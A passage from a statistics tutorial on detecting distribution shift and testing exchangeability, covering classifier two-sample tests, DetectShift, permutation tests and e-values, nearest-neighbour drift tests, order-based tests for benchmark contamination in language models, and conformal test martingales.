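where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. How close a classifier comes to this limit depends on whether it can represent the difference. Suppose the standard deviation of height doubles from 7 to 14 cm while the average stays the same. The best rule calls everyone within about 9.5 cm of the average "reference" and everyone else "new", and it is right 66% of the time. Logistic regression on height alone can only learn that taller people are more likely to be new, or less likely. Neither is true, so it stays near 50%. It would also miss the scrambled weight column from the previous section unless the analyst gave it the product of height and weight as a feature. A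 decision tree could learn both differences.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power. If the trained classifier's true accuracy is $1/2 + \varepsilon$, then

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}} - z_\alpha/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 at the 5% level. With a true accuracy of 57% and 200 held-out observations, the power is only 63%, so the rejection in the example needed some luck. With 800 it would be 99%. If the true accuracy is 52%, a power of 80% takes about 3,900 held-out observations.

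More training data usually raises $\varepsilon$, but every observation used for training lowers $n_{\text{te}}$. A flexible classifier can find more complicated differences but needs more training data to do so. With few observations, splitting the data severely limits both training and testing, which may be why the domain classifier in "Failing Loudly" did so badly with ten images.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a neural network with 20 hidden units and found that larger ones did not do noticeably better. They trained it to distinguish machine-learning papers on different subjects, such as Bayesian inference and neuroscience, and tested it on 138 to 394 held-out examples. It detected the difference at the 1% significance level in all 500 trials of each of five comparisons, while the MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials. When both samples came from the same subject, the classifier raised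 a false alarm in 0.2% of trials. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the MMD test did slightly better than the classifier (100% against 99.7%).

Training also adds randomness, because a network retrained from a different starting point will have a different accuracy. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which applies the test to features extracted from driving data, reports the spread over repeated training runs separately from the uncertainty due to the finite held-out set. An analyst who trains ten classifiers and reports only the best held-out accuracy no longer has a valid p-value. To keep the p-value valid, the analyst has to choose between classifiers using only the training part of the data.

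### How much power does a classifier give up?

Kim and colleagues proved that if a classifier's accuracy stays above chance by some fixed amount as the data grow, the power of the test approaches 1. This holds for any classifier and any number of features, but the result doesn't show how much data the test needs compared with other tests.

To answer that, they studied a case with a known best test. Two normal distributions have the same covariance and different means, and the number of features $d$ grows in proportion to the total number of observations $n$. They compared the accuracy of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier with a straight boundary, with Hotelling's test, which extends the t-test to many features. If $\Psi$ is the distance between the means in units of standard deviation, the covariance is known and the samples are balanced, the powers are

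$$\Phi\left(-z_\alpha + \frac{n\Psi^2}{\sqrt{32\,d}}\right) \text{ for Hotelling's test,} \qquad \Phi\left(-z_\alpha + \frac{n\Psi^2}{\sqrt{32\pi\,d}}\right) \text{ for the classifier.}$$

The formulas differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{\pi}$, so the classifier test needs about 1.77 times as many observations to reach the same power. When Hotelling's test has 80% power, the classifier test has about 40%.

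The loss has two causes. Giving half the data to training, which is the best split in this case, multiplies the second term by 0.71. Counting each prediction only as right or wrong multiplies it by another 0.80. The classifier test loses less when the distributions have heavy tails.

The loss isn't greater because a classifier can predict only slightly better than chance and still give a powerful test, since the test averages over many predictions. In the first version of the paper, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) point out that the number of observations needed to test whether two distributions differ grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the number needed for good predictions typically grows like $d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ features, that is the difference between 100 and 10,000 observations, up to constants.

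Kim and colleagues recommend using a classifier when the data are plentiful and highly structured, as images are, and the analyst doesn't know in advance how the samples might differ. When data are scarce and the analyst can specify the change to look for, they recommend a test designed for that change.

### Learned kernels

Some of the loss is avoidable, because accuracy counts a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%, which makes the statistic noisier than necessary. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) bases its test on the probabilities themselves. Another variant compares the classifier's average score on the two samples.

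Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) show in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that accuracy and the average score are both closely related to the MMD. For accuracy, the kernel equals 1/4 if the classifier labels both observations as new, and 0 otherwise. The MMD with this kernel is $|\text{accuracy} - 1/2|$, so an accuracy of 57% corresponds to an MMD of 0.07.

They then replace this crude kernel with a better one. A neural network turns each observation into features, and a Gaussian kernel measures similarity between those features. They train the network to maximise the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises the test's power in large samples. As with a classifier, they train on one part of the data and test on the other. But a classifier applies a finished rule to the held-out data, whereas the learned kernel only measures similarity,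 and the MMD still uses the held-out data to find where the samples differ.

Liu and colleagues give an example of two distributions, each with nine clusters in the same places but with different shapes. A Gaussian kernel on the raw data treats every direction and cluster alike, so it needs many observations to detect the difference. The learned kernel adapts to each cluster. They report that learned kernels also beat classifier-based tests on images and particle-physics data. The classifier still has a practical advantage because anyone can understand an accuracy of 57%, while the value of an MMD depends on the kernel.

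### Density ratios and the most shifted examples

A rejection only shows that the samples differ. The fitted classifier can also indicate where. If $\hat p(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that $x$ is new, and it was trained on $n_1$ reference and $n_2$ new observations, then

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{n_1}{n_2} \cdot \frac{\hat p(x)}{1 - \hat p(x)}$$

estimates how many times more common $x$ is in the new data than in the reference data. This is called the density ratio. With balanced samples, an observation with $\hat p(x) = 0.8$ is four times as common as before. These ratios are also the weights that correct for covariate shift, so the same classifier can detect the shift and help to repair the model.

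Sorting the held-out observations by $\hat p(x)$ puts those most typical of the new data at the top for inspection. The classifier's weights can also show which features distinguish the two samples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that their network relied on the eyebrows, smile lines and lips to tell the facial expressions apart, and on words such as "Markov" and "Laplace" to identify the Bayesian inference papers.

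### DetectShift: which distribution has changed?

Maia Polo and colleagues base their separate tests for each kind of shift on density ratios, in a method called DetectShift. It measures every shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log r$ over the new distribution and is zero only if the distributions are equal. To estimate it, they train a classifier on one part of the data and average its $\log \hat r$ over the new observations in the other part. They do this with $(X, Y)$, with $X$ alone and with $Y$ alone. (When $Y$ has only a few values, they use its frequencies directly.) The two conditional divergences follow by subtraction, because

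$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y} = \mathrm{KL}_X + \mathrm{KL}_{Y \mid X} = \mathrm{KL}_Y + \mathrm{KL}_{X \mid Y}.$$

In the influenza example from the first section, influenza rises from 5% to 30% of patients, and the fever rates within each group stay the same. The table gives the true divergences for this example and shows how DetectShift creates the artificial datasets it needs for each p-value.

| Distribution | KL divergence | How to create the comparison datasets |
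|---|---|---|
| $P(X, Y)$ | 0.324 | Shuffle the labels "reference" and "new" |
| $P(X)$ | 0.075 | Shuffle the labels "reference" and "new" |
| $P(Y)$ | 0.324 | Shuffle the labels "reference" and "new" |
| $P(X \mid Y)$ | 0 | Shuffle these labels separately within each class $Y$ |
| $P(Y \mid X)$ | 0.249 | Replace each new $Y$ by a random draw from a model of $Y$ given $X$ |

The change in $P(Y)$ accounts for the whole shift, so it is label shift. An analyst who looked only at fevers would see less than a quarter of the shift.

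The first four tests control the false-alarm rate no matter how bad the classifiers are, though the fourth does so only when $Y$ is discrete. The test for $P(Y \mid X)$ is only approximately valid, because its false-alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$ by up to the error in the model of $Y$ given $X$, measured by total variation over the whole set of new labels.

In simulations, each test detected only its own kind of shift. DetectShift had about the same power as existing tests for changes in $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$, and clearly more for changes in $P(X \mid Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$. The comparison for $P(Y \mid X)$ gave every method the correct conditional distribution, which an analyst would not have in practice.

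Maia Polo and colleagues then tried three kinds of real data:

- They mixed handwritten digits from a second collection, USPS, into MNIST. DetectShift found changes in $P(X)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$ but not in $P(Y)$ or $P(Y \mid X)$, which suggests that reweighting the training images should be enough. It did improve the accuracy of a logistic regression model.
- They changed the class frequencies in two image collections and a set of product reviews, which is pure label shift. Unless the change was small, DetectShift found every shift except one in $P(X \mid Y)$, as it should. The older tests missed the change in $P(Y \mid X)$.
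- They followed credit records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020. The total shift grew throughout, and from February 2020 a larger share of it came from $P(Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$. They speculate that banks' relief measures during the pandemic were the cause, but the data can't confirm this.

The main limitation is that all of these tests except the one for $P(X)$ need labels for at least some of the new data.

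*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) tests for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with another method, one closer to the original accuracy test. It weights the new observations so that their inputs have the same distribution as the reference inputs. If $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed, the weighted pairs $(X, Y)$ then have the same distribution as the reference pairs, and every classifier has a weighted accuracy of 1/2. This holds only if the weights are correct. The weights are density ratios that the analyst has to estimate, so the method sets aside a larger sample for estimating them.

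### When the classifier finds an irrelevant difference

A strong classifier will use any difference between the samples. If the reference photographs are PNG files and the new ones are JPEG files, a network could separate them almost perfectly by the faint traces that JPEG compression leaves in the pixels, even if the photographs show the same kinds of things. A column of dates perfectly separates last year's records from this year's. In both cases, the test is right to reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same, but the result isn't useful to the analyst and can hide a difference that matters.

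Lopez-Paz and Oquab used classifiers to test generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce artificial images. Classifiers that worked on raw pixels distinguished real images from artificial ones almost perfectly, however good the artificial ones looked, because the GANs had left a faint checkerboard pattern in every image they produced.

They fixed this by replacing the pixels with features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. These features respond mainly to patterns such as edges and textures. The test could then distinguish better generators from worse ones. But as with the blurred digits, the features can discard the shift the analyst is looking for.

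The analyst can also remove suspected traces by saving both samples in the same file format and deleting dates and identification numbers. Looking at the highest-scoring observations and the most heavily weighted features can reveal traces that nobody suspected. Running the test on two ordinary batches from before the suspected change provides a baseline. If a classifier tells last March from last April with 60% accuracy, then 60% accuracy on this month's data is no cause for concern.

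A random split can cause a false alarm when observations are not independent. If the samples consist of video frames from a few dozen drives, the split puts nearly identical frames into both parts. The classifier can then recognise individual drives and score well above 50% even if both sets of drives come from the same distribution. To avoid this, the analyst should keep each drive entirely in one part and count drives rather than frames when setting the threshold.

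If a classifier reaches 100% accuracy on two shifts, its accuracy can't show which shift is larger. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) gives an example in which a classifier separates the samples of two different models from the same data with 100% accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest limiting the classifier's flexibility, or measuring how quickly it learns to separate the samples.

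### Comparing losses instead of data

In *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling*, Harel, Crammer and colleagues (2014) avoid flagging irrelevant differences by testing for changes in the prediction model's loss, such as its error rate. They argue that if a sensor breaks but the model hardly uses it, the change should not trigger retraining, which would throw away good data.

Their method works on a sequence of labelled observations in time order:

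1. Train a model on the earlier observations and measure its loss on the most recent ones.
2. Shuffle all these observations, split them into parts of the same sizes, train a new model on the first part and measure its loss on the second. Repeat this many times.
3. Report a change if the loss on the time-ordered split differs too much from the losses on the shuffled splits.

Suppose a model trained on data from January to June gets 18% of July's cases wrong, while models trained and tested on shuffled data from all seven months get about 12% wrong. July was then harder to predict from the earlier months than chance would explain.

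The null hypothesis is different from that of a two-sample test. Let $f$ be the model trained on the earlier period $I$, and let $R_I(f)$ and $R_J(f)$ be its average expected losses in that period and in the recent period $J$. The null hypothesis is

$$|R_I(f) - R_J(f)| \leq \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change that the analyst is willing to ignore. The distribution may change in any way that leaves the loss nearly the same. Harel and colleagues call a larger change in loss "concept drift", but it need not be a concept shift in the sense used here. If the share of difficult cases rises, the loss rises too, even though $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same as before.

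They offer two ways to decide what counts as too much. The first, a mathematical bound, is very cautious. With 200 recent observations and an error probability of 5%, it requires a difference in loss of at least 0.21 even when $\Delta$ is zero. The second, a permutation test, ranks the time-ordered loss among the shuffled ones. It is more sensitive, but its usual guarantee requires the observations to be exchangeable, which is a stronger condition than an unchanged loss.

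Both can miss slow drift, because the loss changes little from one period to the next. If a result is suspicious but not conclusive, Harel and colleagues therefore keep the old training period and test it against later and later data. Unlike tests based on disagreement between models, the method needs the true label of every new observation. It also assumes that observations are independent over time. When they are not, Harel and colleagues suggest shuffling whole blocks of consecutive observations and dropping the start of each block.

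## How can a finished dataset be tested for exchangeability?

Two-sample tests and classifiers need a boundary between old and new data, which many datasets lack. For a folder of images that several people collected over a year, for example, an analyst can instead run a permutation test on the order of the images. The choice of statistic determines which violations the test can detect.

### Four statistics for order

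The runs test counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of equal values. The sequence 0000011111 has two runs and 0101010101 has ten. With $N_0$ zeros and $N_1$ ones, the average number of runs over all $N!$ reorderings is $1 + 2N_0N_1/N$, which is six for both sequences. Too few runs mean that similar values cluster, and too many mean that they alternate. If the data are numbers that take more than two values, the analyst first records whether each one is above or below the median, but this discards the distance from the median.

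Serial correlation keeps that information. It measures how strongly each value resembles the next:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(z_i - \bar z)(z_{i+1} - \bar z)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - \bar z)^2}.$$

Under exchangeability, $r$ is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. When the data are zeros and ones, $r$ measures almost the same thing as the number of runs.

A rank-trend test replaces each value by its rank and correlates the ranks with the positions 1 to $n$. A split test cuts the sequence after each position $k$ in turn, compares the averages on the two sides, and takes the largest standardised difference:

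$$\max_k \sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}}\;\frac{|\bar z_{\text{after}} - \bar z_{\text{before}}|}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the whole sequence. Searching for the cut has a price. If the analyst knows the date of the change, a difference above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Trying every cut in the middle 70% of a long sequence raises the threshold to about 3.

| Statistic | Detects well | Tends to miss |
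|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Clustering or alternation of neighbours | Slow drift, patterns such as 00110011 |
| Serial correlation | Dependence between neighbours | Slow drift, dependence only at longer distances |
| Rank trend | A steady rise or fall | A rise that later reverses, dependence between neighbours |
| Largest split | A lasting jump at an unknown time | A brief change that reverses |

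Tests can differ greatly in their power to detect a given violation. Suppose 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements drift upwards by half a standard deviation from start to finish. A one-sided rank-trend test at the 5% level detects this more than 99% of the time. A serial-correlation test detects it about 16% of the time, because the drift between one measurement and the next is tiny. If there is instead no drift but neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.2, the serial-correlation test detects this almost every time, while the trend test rejects about 9% of the time.

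None of the four statistics is good at detecting a change in spread, but an analyst can look for one by applying them to each value's squared distance from the average. An analyst who tries several statistics and reports the smallest p-value needs the Bonferroni correction.

Even a well-chosen statistic may need a lot of data. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) studies permutation tests for streaks in sequences of hits and misses, such as a basketball player's shots. Of the combinations of streak model and test it considers, power is highest when only the previous shot affects the next one and the test looks back exactly one shot. In that case, if a player hits 55% of shots after a hit and 45% after a miss, the test has a power of only about 26% with 100 shots and needs about 620 shots to reach 80%.

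### From a p-value to an e-value

A permutation p-value uses only the rank of the original order among the shuffled ones. An e-value also uses the size of the statistic. Koning (2023), in *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values*, shows that any nonnegative statistic $T$ with a positive average gives an e-value:

$$E(z) = \frac{T(z)}{\text{average of } T \text{ over all reorderings of } z}.$$

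The average of $E$ over all reorderings is 1, and under exchangeability every reordering is equally likely, so the expectation of $E$ is also 1. For long sequences, an average over random shuffles can replace the full average.

The ordinary permutation test is a special case. A sceptic who bets everything on a p-value of at most 0.05 receives 20 times the stake if that happens and nothing otherwise. With other choices of $T$, the bet pays a moderate amount for moderate evidence.

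If the sceptic suspects a particular alternative distribution $Q$, the natural choice for $T$ is the probability that $Q$ gives to the observed order. In *Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives* (2023), Vovk proves that this choice maximises the expected logarithm of the e-value when $Q$ is true. The logarithm matters because a sceptic who reinvests the winnings from each dataset in the next multiplies the e-values, so their average logarithm determines how fast the capital grows.

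Analysts can also multiply e-values to pool weak evidence. Koning does this with the e-values of different basketball players, because a single player's shots provide little evidence about streaks.

### Vovk's mixture of Markov chains

An analyst rarely knows the exact alternative. Vovk therefore mixes many of them, for sequences of zeros and ones. In a Markov chain, the next value depends only on the current one. Two numbers describe the chain: the probability $\pi_{01}$ that a 1 follows a 0, and the probability $\pi_{10}$ that a 0 follows a 1. Vovk draws both uniformly between 0 and 1 and chooses the first value by a fair coin toss. If $N_{ij}$ counts how often $i$ is directly followed by $j$, this mixture gives a sequence the probability

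$$Q(z) = \frac12 \cdot \frac{N_{00}!\,N_{01}!}{(N_{00}+N_{01}+1)!} \cdot \frac{N_{10}!\,N_{11}!}{(N_{10}+N_{11}+1)!}.$$

The e-value is $Q(z)$ divided by its average over all orders with the same number of ones. Listing these orders is impossible for long sequences: with 500 zeros and 500 ones there are about $10^{299}$. Vovk avoids the list in three steps:

1. Group the orders by their first value, last value and transition counts. All orders in a group have the same probability under $Q$.
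2. Use a known formula from graph theory to count the orders in each group.
3. Add up the groups. The sum reduces to at most four simple fractions.

The computing time grows linearly with the length of the data, because the only step that depends on the length is counting the transitions, which takes one pass.

When there are $m$ zeros and $m$ ones, the mixture gives their possible orders a total probability of $1/(m+1)$. With five of each there are 252 orders, so their average probability is $1/(6 \times 252) = 1/1512$.

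### One example, two measures of evidence

For 0000011111, the transition counts are $N_{00} = 4$, $N_{01} = 1$, $N_{10} = 0$ and $N_{11} = 4$. The formula gives $Q = 1/300$, so the e-value is $1512/300 = 5.04$. The alternating sequence 0101010101 has $Q = 1/60$ and an e-value of 25.2.

Of the 252 orders, only two have two runs and only two have ten. A runs test for too few runs therefore gives 0000011111 a p-value of $2/252 \approx 0.008$, and a test for too many runs gives the alternating sequence the same p-value. The table adds a third sequence, a two-sided trend test, and an e-value for another alternative, in which the probability of ones changes once, at a random position, and is unknown on each side.

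| Sequence | p, too few runs | p, too many runs | p, trend | e, Markov mixture | e, one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000011111 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.008 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 0101010101 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.69 | 25.2 | 0.6 |
| 0001111100 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

An e-value has to reach 20 to reject exchangeability at the 5% level. The Markov e-value for 0000011111 is below 20, so it does not reject exchangeability, but the runs test does.

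The main reason is that the sceptic spreads the bets. Someone who had bet only on the two orders with two runs would have $252/2 = 126$, but would have lost everything on any other order. Vovk's mixture also puts money on alternation and everything in between, which leaves less on this outcome. The p-value of 0.008 is valid only if the analyst decided beforehand to look for too few runs. An analyst who would have accepted either extreme has to report $4/252 \approx 0.016$.

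The mixture favours the alternating sequence because a single Markov chain, one that always switches, predicts every value after the first. That chain gives the sequence a probability of 1/2. No chain predicts a single switch halfway through, and the best one gives 0000011111 a probability of only 0.04. An alternative with one change fits that sequence better and nearly doubles its e-value.

A p-value of 0.008 controls false alarms at a level the analyst fixed in advance. Koning notes that the reciprocal of an e-value, about 0.2 here, remains valid in a certain average sense even if the analyst chooses the level after seeing the data. Because this guarantee is stronger, the evidence appears weaker. The gap matters less with more data: for ten zeros followed by ten ones, the Markov e-value is already 924.

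### How the Markov e-value performs

Vovk ran 100,000 simulations with each of two fixed chains. With 20 observations and a 10% chance of switching at every step, the e-value had a geometric mean of about 17. With 400 observations and a 40% chance of switching, which is much closer to independent coin tosses, the geometric mean was about 270.

He also tried a cruder e-value, which divides $Q(z)$ by the largest probability any exchangeable distribution gives to the sequence. For 0000011111, that probability is 1/252 and the cruder e-value is 0.84. Its geometric means in the two simulations were about 0.8 and 1.2, so it gave almost no evidence against exchangeability, although the exact version gave plenty.

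When Vovk drew a new chain at random for every simulation, the e-values varied enormously. With 1,000 observations, the median was about $10^{14}$, but 5% were below 0.1 and another 5% were above $10^{134}$. This is partly because some chains produce almost independent observations. If $\pi_{01} + \pi_{10} = 1$, the next value does not depend on the current one, so there is no dependence to detect. Vovk concludes that the average logarithm of the e-value describes long-run growth over many datasets but can be very different from what an analyst should expect from a single dataset.

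The e-value also depends on the alternative. The sequence 0011 repeated five times is perfectly predictable, but its Markov e-value is only 0.29. A 0 is followed by 0 as often as by 1, so the previous value alone is almost no help in predicting the next. A Markov alternative can also miss a change in the frequency of ones. If their share rises from 40% to 60% halfway through 1,000 independent observations, the correlation between neighbours is only about 0.04, while a split test would easily detect the change.

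Vovk worked out the algorithm only for binary data. An analyst could apply it to a record of a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, but not directly to the images.

### Nearest neighbours for images and text

Images have no natural ranking, so the analyst needs another way to compare the data with their order. Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller (2023), in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors*, ask whether similar observations also lie close together in the dataset. Their test works as follows:

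1. Turn each observation into a vector, for instance with a pretrained network, and find its $k = 10$ nearest neighbours among these vectors.
2. For each observation $i$ and each of its neighbours $j$, record the distance in the dataset order, $|i - j|$.
3. Compare the distribution of these distances with the distribution for all pairs of observations. The statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, as in the KS test.
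4. Shuffle the order 25 times and recompute the statistic. The neighbours stay the same, so the expensive first step runs only once.

In a dataset of 1,000 images, 19% of all pairs lie within 100 places of each other in the dataset order. If 30% of nearest-neighbour pairs do, the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is at least 0.11. Shuffling is necessary because the usual KS threshold assumes that the distances are independent, and they are not, since one image can be a neighbour of many others.

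With 25 shuffles, the standard permutation p-value cannot fall below $1/26 \approx 0.038$. Cummings and colleagues get smaller p-values by fitting a smooth curve to the 25 shuffled statistics. The exact permutation guarantee doesn't cover these extrapolated p-values, so an analyst who needs a strict false-alarm rate should use more shuffles instead.

They first compared the test with two others on simulated points in the plane, using 1,000 points and 50 repetitions for each type of violation:

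- The centres of ten clusters drifted steadily.
- The spread of every cluster suddenly grew by half midway.
- Each point depended on the three before it.

Only the nearest-neighbour test reliably separated the original data from shuffled copies in all three cases. A standard autocorrelation test did very well on the dependent points but poorly on the change in spread. A test that measured how well principal components reconstruct later data did poorly in most cases. The dependent points are not quite identically distributed, although Cummings and colleagues describe them that way. Each coordinate has variance 1 for the first three points and 2.22 for the fourth, but the main violation is still the dependence.

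The next experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs. The test gave low p-values in almost every repetition when 10,000 images were sorted by class, when the class frequencies changed gradually over 5,000 images, and when 250 aeroplanes appeared in a row among 2,500 images. For images in random order, the p-values looked uniform, as they should. The results are histograms of p-values for fairly strong violations, so they don't show how small a change the test could detect.

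A low p-value doesn't show where the problem is, so Cummings and colleagues also compute the statistic for each observation and plot it against position. In the aeroplane example, the plot dipped clearly at the inserted images.

The test can miss a violation for several reasons:

- It doesn't use the labels, so it misses a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ that leaves the inputs as they were.
- Like the two-sample tests on reduced images, it sees only what the vectors contain.
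- It can miss alternation. If two cameras take turns, an image's neighbours may all come from the same camera and lie 2, 4, 6 or more places away. The cumulative curve of these even distances is almost the same as the curve for all distances.

A test can also reject exchangeability because someone sorted the files by class after collecting them, in which case the result reflects how the data were stored rather than drift. If the order reflects the time of collection and the data drift, Cummings and colleagues recommend testing a model on the latest observations instead of a random sample, because the latest observations resemble future data more closely.

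### Testing a language model for contamination

Researchers have also used order tests to check what text a language model was trained on. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, which can include the benchmarks later used to evaluate them. This overlap, called contamination, can inflate scores because the model may have memorised the answers. Developers often keep the training data secret, so outsiders need an indirect test.

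*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a language model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled orders. If the examples are exchangeable and the model was not trained on them, the published order should not tend to be more probable than the shuffled ones. A model that memorised the file may give the published order a much higher probability.

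This test assumes that the benchmark is exchangeable, and its null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark. A rejection is therefore evidence of contamination, provided that the published order was arbitrary.

The basic version is a permutation test on the whole benchmark. It needs a huge number of shuffles to reach very small p-values, and every shuffle requires another run of the model. Oren and colleagues therefore also developed a faster version:

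1. Cut the benchmark into consecutive pieces, for example 50.
2. For each piece, subtract the average log-probability of its shuffled versions from the log-probability of its published order.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

This version gives only approximate p-values, and their justification assumes IID examples. But the test can combine small advantages from many pieces into strong evidence.

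To check their method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. They shuffled each set first to guarantee that its order was arbitrary. The faster test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, with p-values of $2 \times 10^{-11}$ or less, but missed all three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

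They then tested public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline after correcting for the number of tests.

As a control, they included BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. If this model also assigns a higher probability to the published order, the order itself must contain a pattern. They excluded 14 of the 57 files of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, based on the results from BioMedLM and from GPT-2, which is older than MMLU.

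### What later contamination studies found

Later studies found both false negatives and false positives. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained two models separately on each of three English test sets. All six resulting models scored above 90% on the set they had seen, but the order test detected only two of them at the 5% level. They also trained models on translations of the test sets into seven languages. The order test flagged one of those 42 models, when chance alone would produce about two, although many of them had clearly inflated scores on the English benchmark.

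Some of the test's misses may be due to shuffling. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that the test assumes the model saw the examples in their published order, an assumption a developer could break by shuffling them before training. A translated benchmark has a further problem, because the English text that the test examines never appeared in training.

A high p-value from the order test is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because a model that learned a shuffled or translated copy of the benchmark could still pass. Combining the test with other methods helps. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) used the order test and two other methods on 14 models and four benchmarks to select uncontaminated model-benchmark pairs.

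The test can also indicate contamination where there is none. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) tested seven models on seven benchmarks and reported contamination in 45 of the 49 pairs. It did not report a control model or a check that the order of the examples was arbitrary. One of the benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If these questions are listed together, even a model that never saw the benchmark could assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Some of the 45 results may reflect real contamination, but the test alone can't show how many.

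Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, found such a false lead when testing models that answer questions about medical images. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the general model LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002. But BLIP-2, an older model with no documented training on medical questions, had a p-value of 0.0016. Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the benchmark's order, which they think groups questions by source slide.

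On a public copy of another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five suspected models had p-values below 0.003, while BLIP-2 had 1.000. Xu and colleagues recommend treating this copy as contaminated. They also replaced the published order with an arbitrary one based on a code computed from each example's identifier, and the signal disappeared. This check doesn't show whether the signal came from a memorised sequence or from grouping by topic, because the arbitrary order removes both.

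The control result does not rule out a pattern in the published order of OmniMedVQA. On PathVQA, BLIP-2 had a very low p-value but a second control model, InstructBLIP, had a p-value of 1.000, so an order effect can appear in one control and not in another. BLIP-2's p-value on OmniMedVQA, which rounds to 1.000, is also suspicious. If the order were arbitrary and there were no ties, such a value would be as rare as one below 0.0005. It suggests that BLIP-2 assigned the published order an unusually low probability, which would mean that the order has a pattern.

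Benchmark publishers can remove this doubt by shuffling their benchmarks and announcing it, as Oren and colleagues urge. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that a claim about training data needs a known false-alarm rate, which is easy to calculate when the creator chose the data at random from a known set of alternatives. A random order meets that condition. Because shuffling hides drift, publishers should also store the collection dates separately.

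## How can exchangeability be tested while the data arrive?

Permutation tests need a finished dataset. An analyst who monitors a deployed model never has one, and can't repeat a 5% test after every new observation, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Online tests solve this with a series of bets. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair if the data are exchangeable. A large capital is evidence against exchangeability, and the analyst can check it at any time.

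The odds have to be fair under every exchangeable distribution, although nobody knows the distribution of data such as hospital images. The most common solution is the conformal test martingale, which replaces each observation with a rank and bets on the ranks.

### From observations to p-values

A conformity score turns observation $i$ into a number $a_i$. If a model predicts $\hat y$ and the true value is $y$, the score could be the error $y - \hat y$. The score may also compare an observation with all the others seen so far, as long as it ignores their order. When observation $n$ arrives, its conformal p-value is

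$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \leq n : a_i < a_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \leq n : a_i = a_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the first three scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the fourth is 0.4. Two scores are smaller and one is equal (the new score itself), so $p_4 = (2 + \theta_4)/4$, a random number between 0.5 and 0.75.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. This is because, if we know the first $n$ observations but not their order, each is equally likely to have come last. The newest score is therefore equally likely to have any rank, and $\theta_n$ spreads $p_n$ evenly over the gap between ranks. Learning which observation came last gives no information about the order of the rest, so the same argument applies to $p_{n-1}$, and so on back to $p_1$.

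This theorem lets us test against a single known distribution instead of a huge family of possible ones. One in twenty conformal p-values is below 0.05 even when nothing is wrong, so the evidence comes from the pattern of p-values rather than from any single small one. For example, if a model's errors drift upwards, too many p-values will be close to 1.

### Betting against uniformity

Before each p-value arrives, the bettor chooses a betting function $f_n$, which is nonnegative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The choice may depend on all earlier p-values. The capital then changes to

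$$M_n = M_{n-1}\, f_n(p_n).$$

If $p_n$ is uniform, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain or lose. A process with this property is a martingale. The capital also never becomes negative, and for such a martingale Ville's inequality holds:

$$P(M_n \geq c \text{ for some } n) \leq 1/c.$$

Markov's inequality bounds the capital only at a single time, but it extends to all times if the bettor stops betting as soon as the capital reaches $c$, because stopping can't raise the expected capital in a fair game above 1. An analyst who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues.

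### The Simple Jumper

Any rule for choosing $f_n$ gives a valid test, but only a good rule gives a powerful one. Vovk and colleagues use a simple one called the Simple Jumper. It divides the capital equally between three accounts, which use the betting functions

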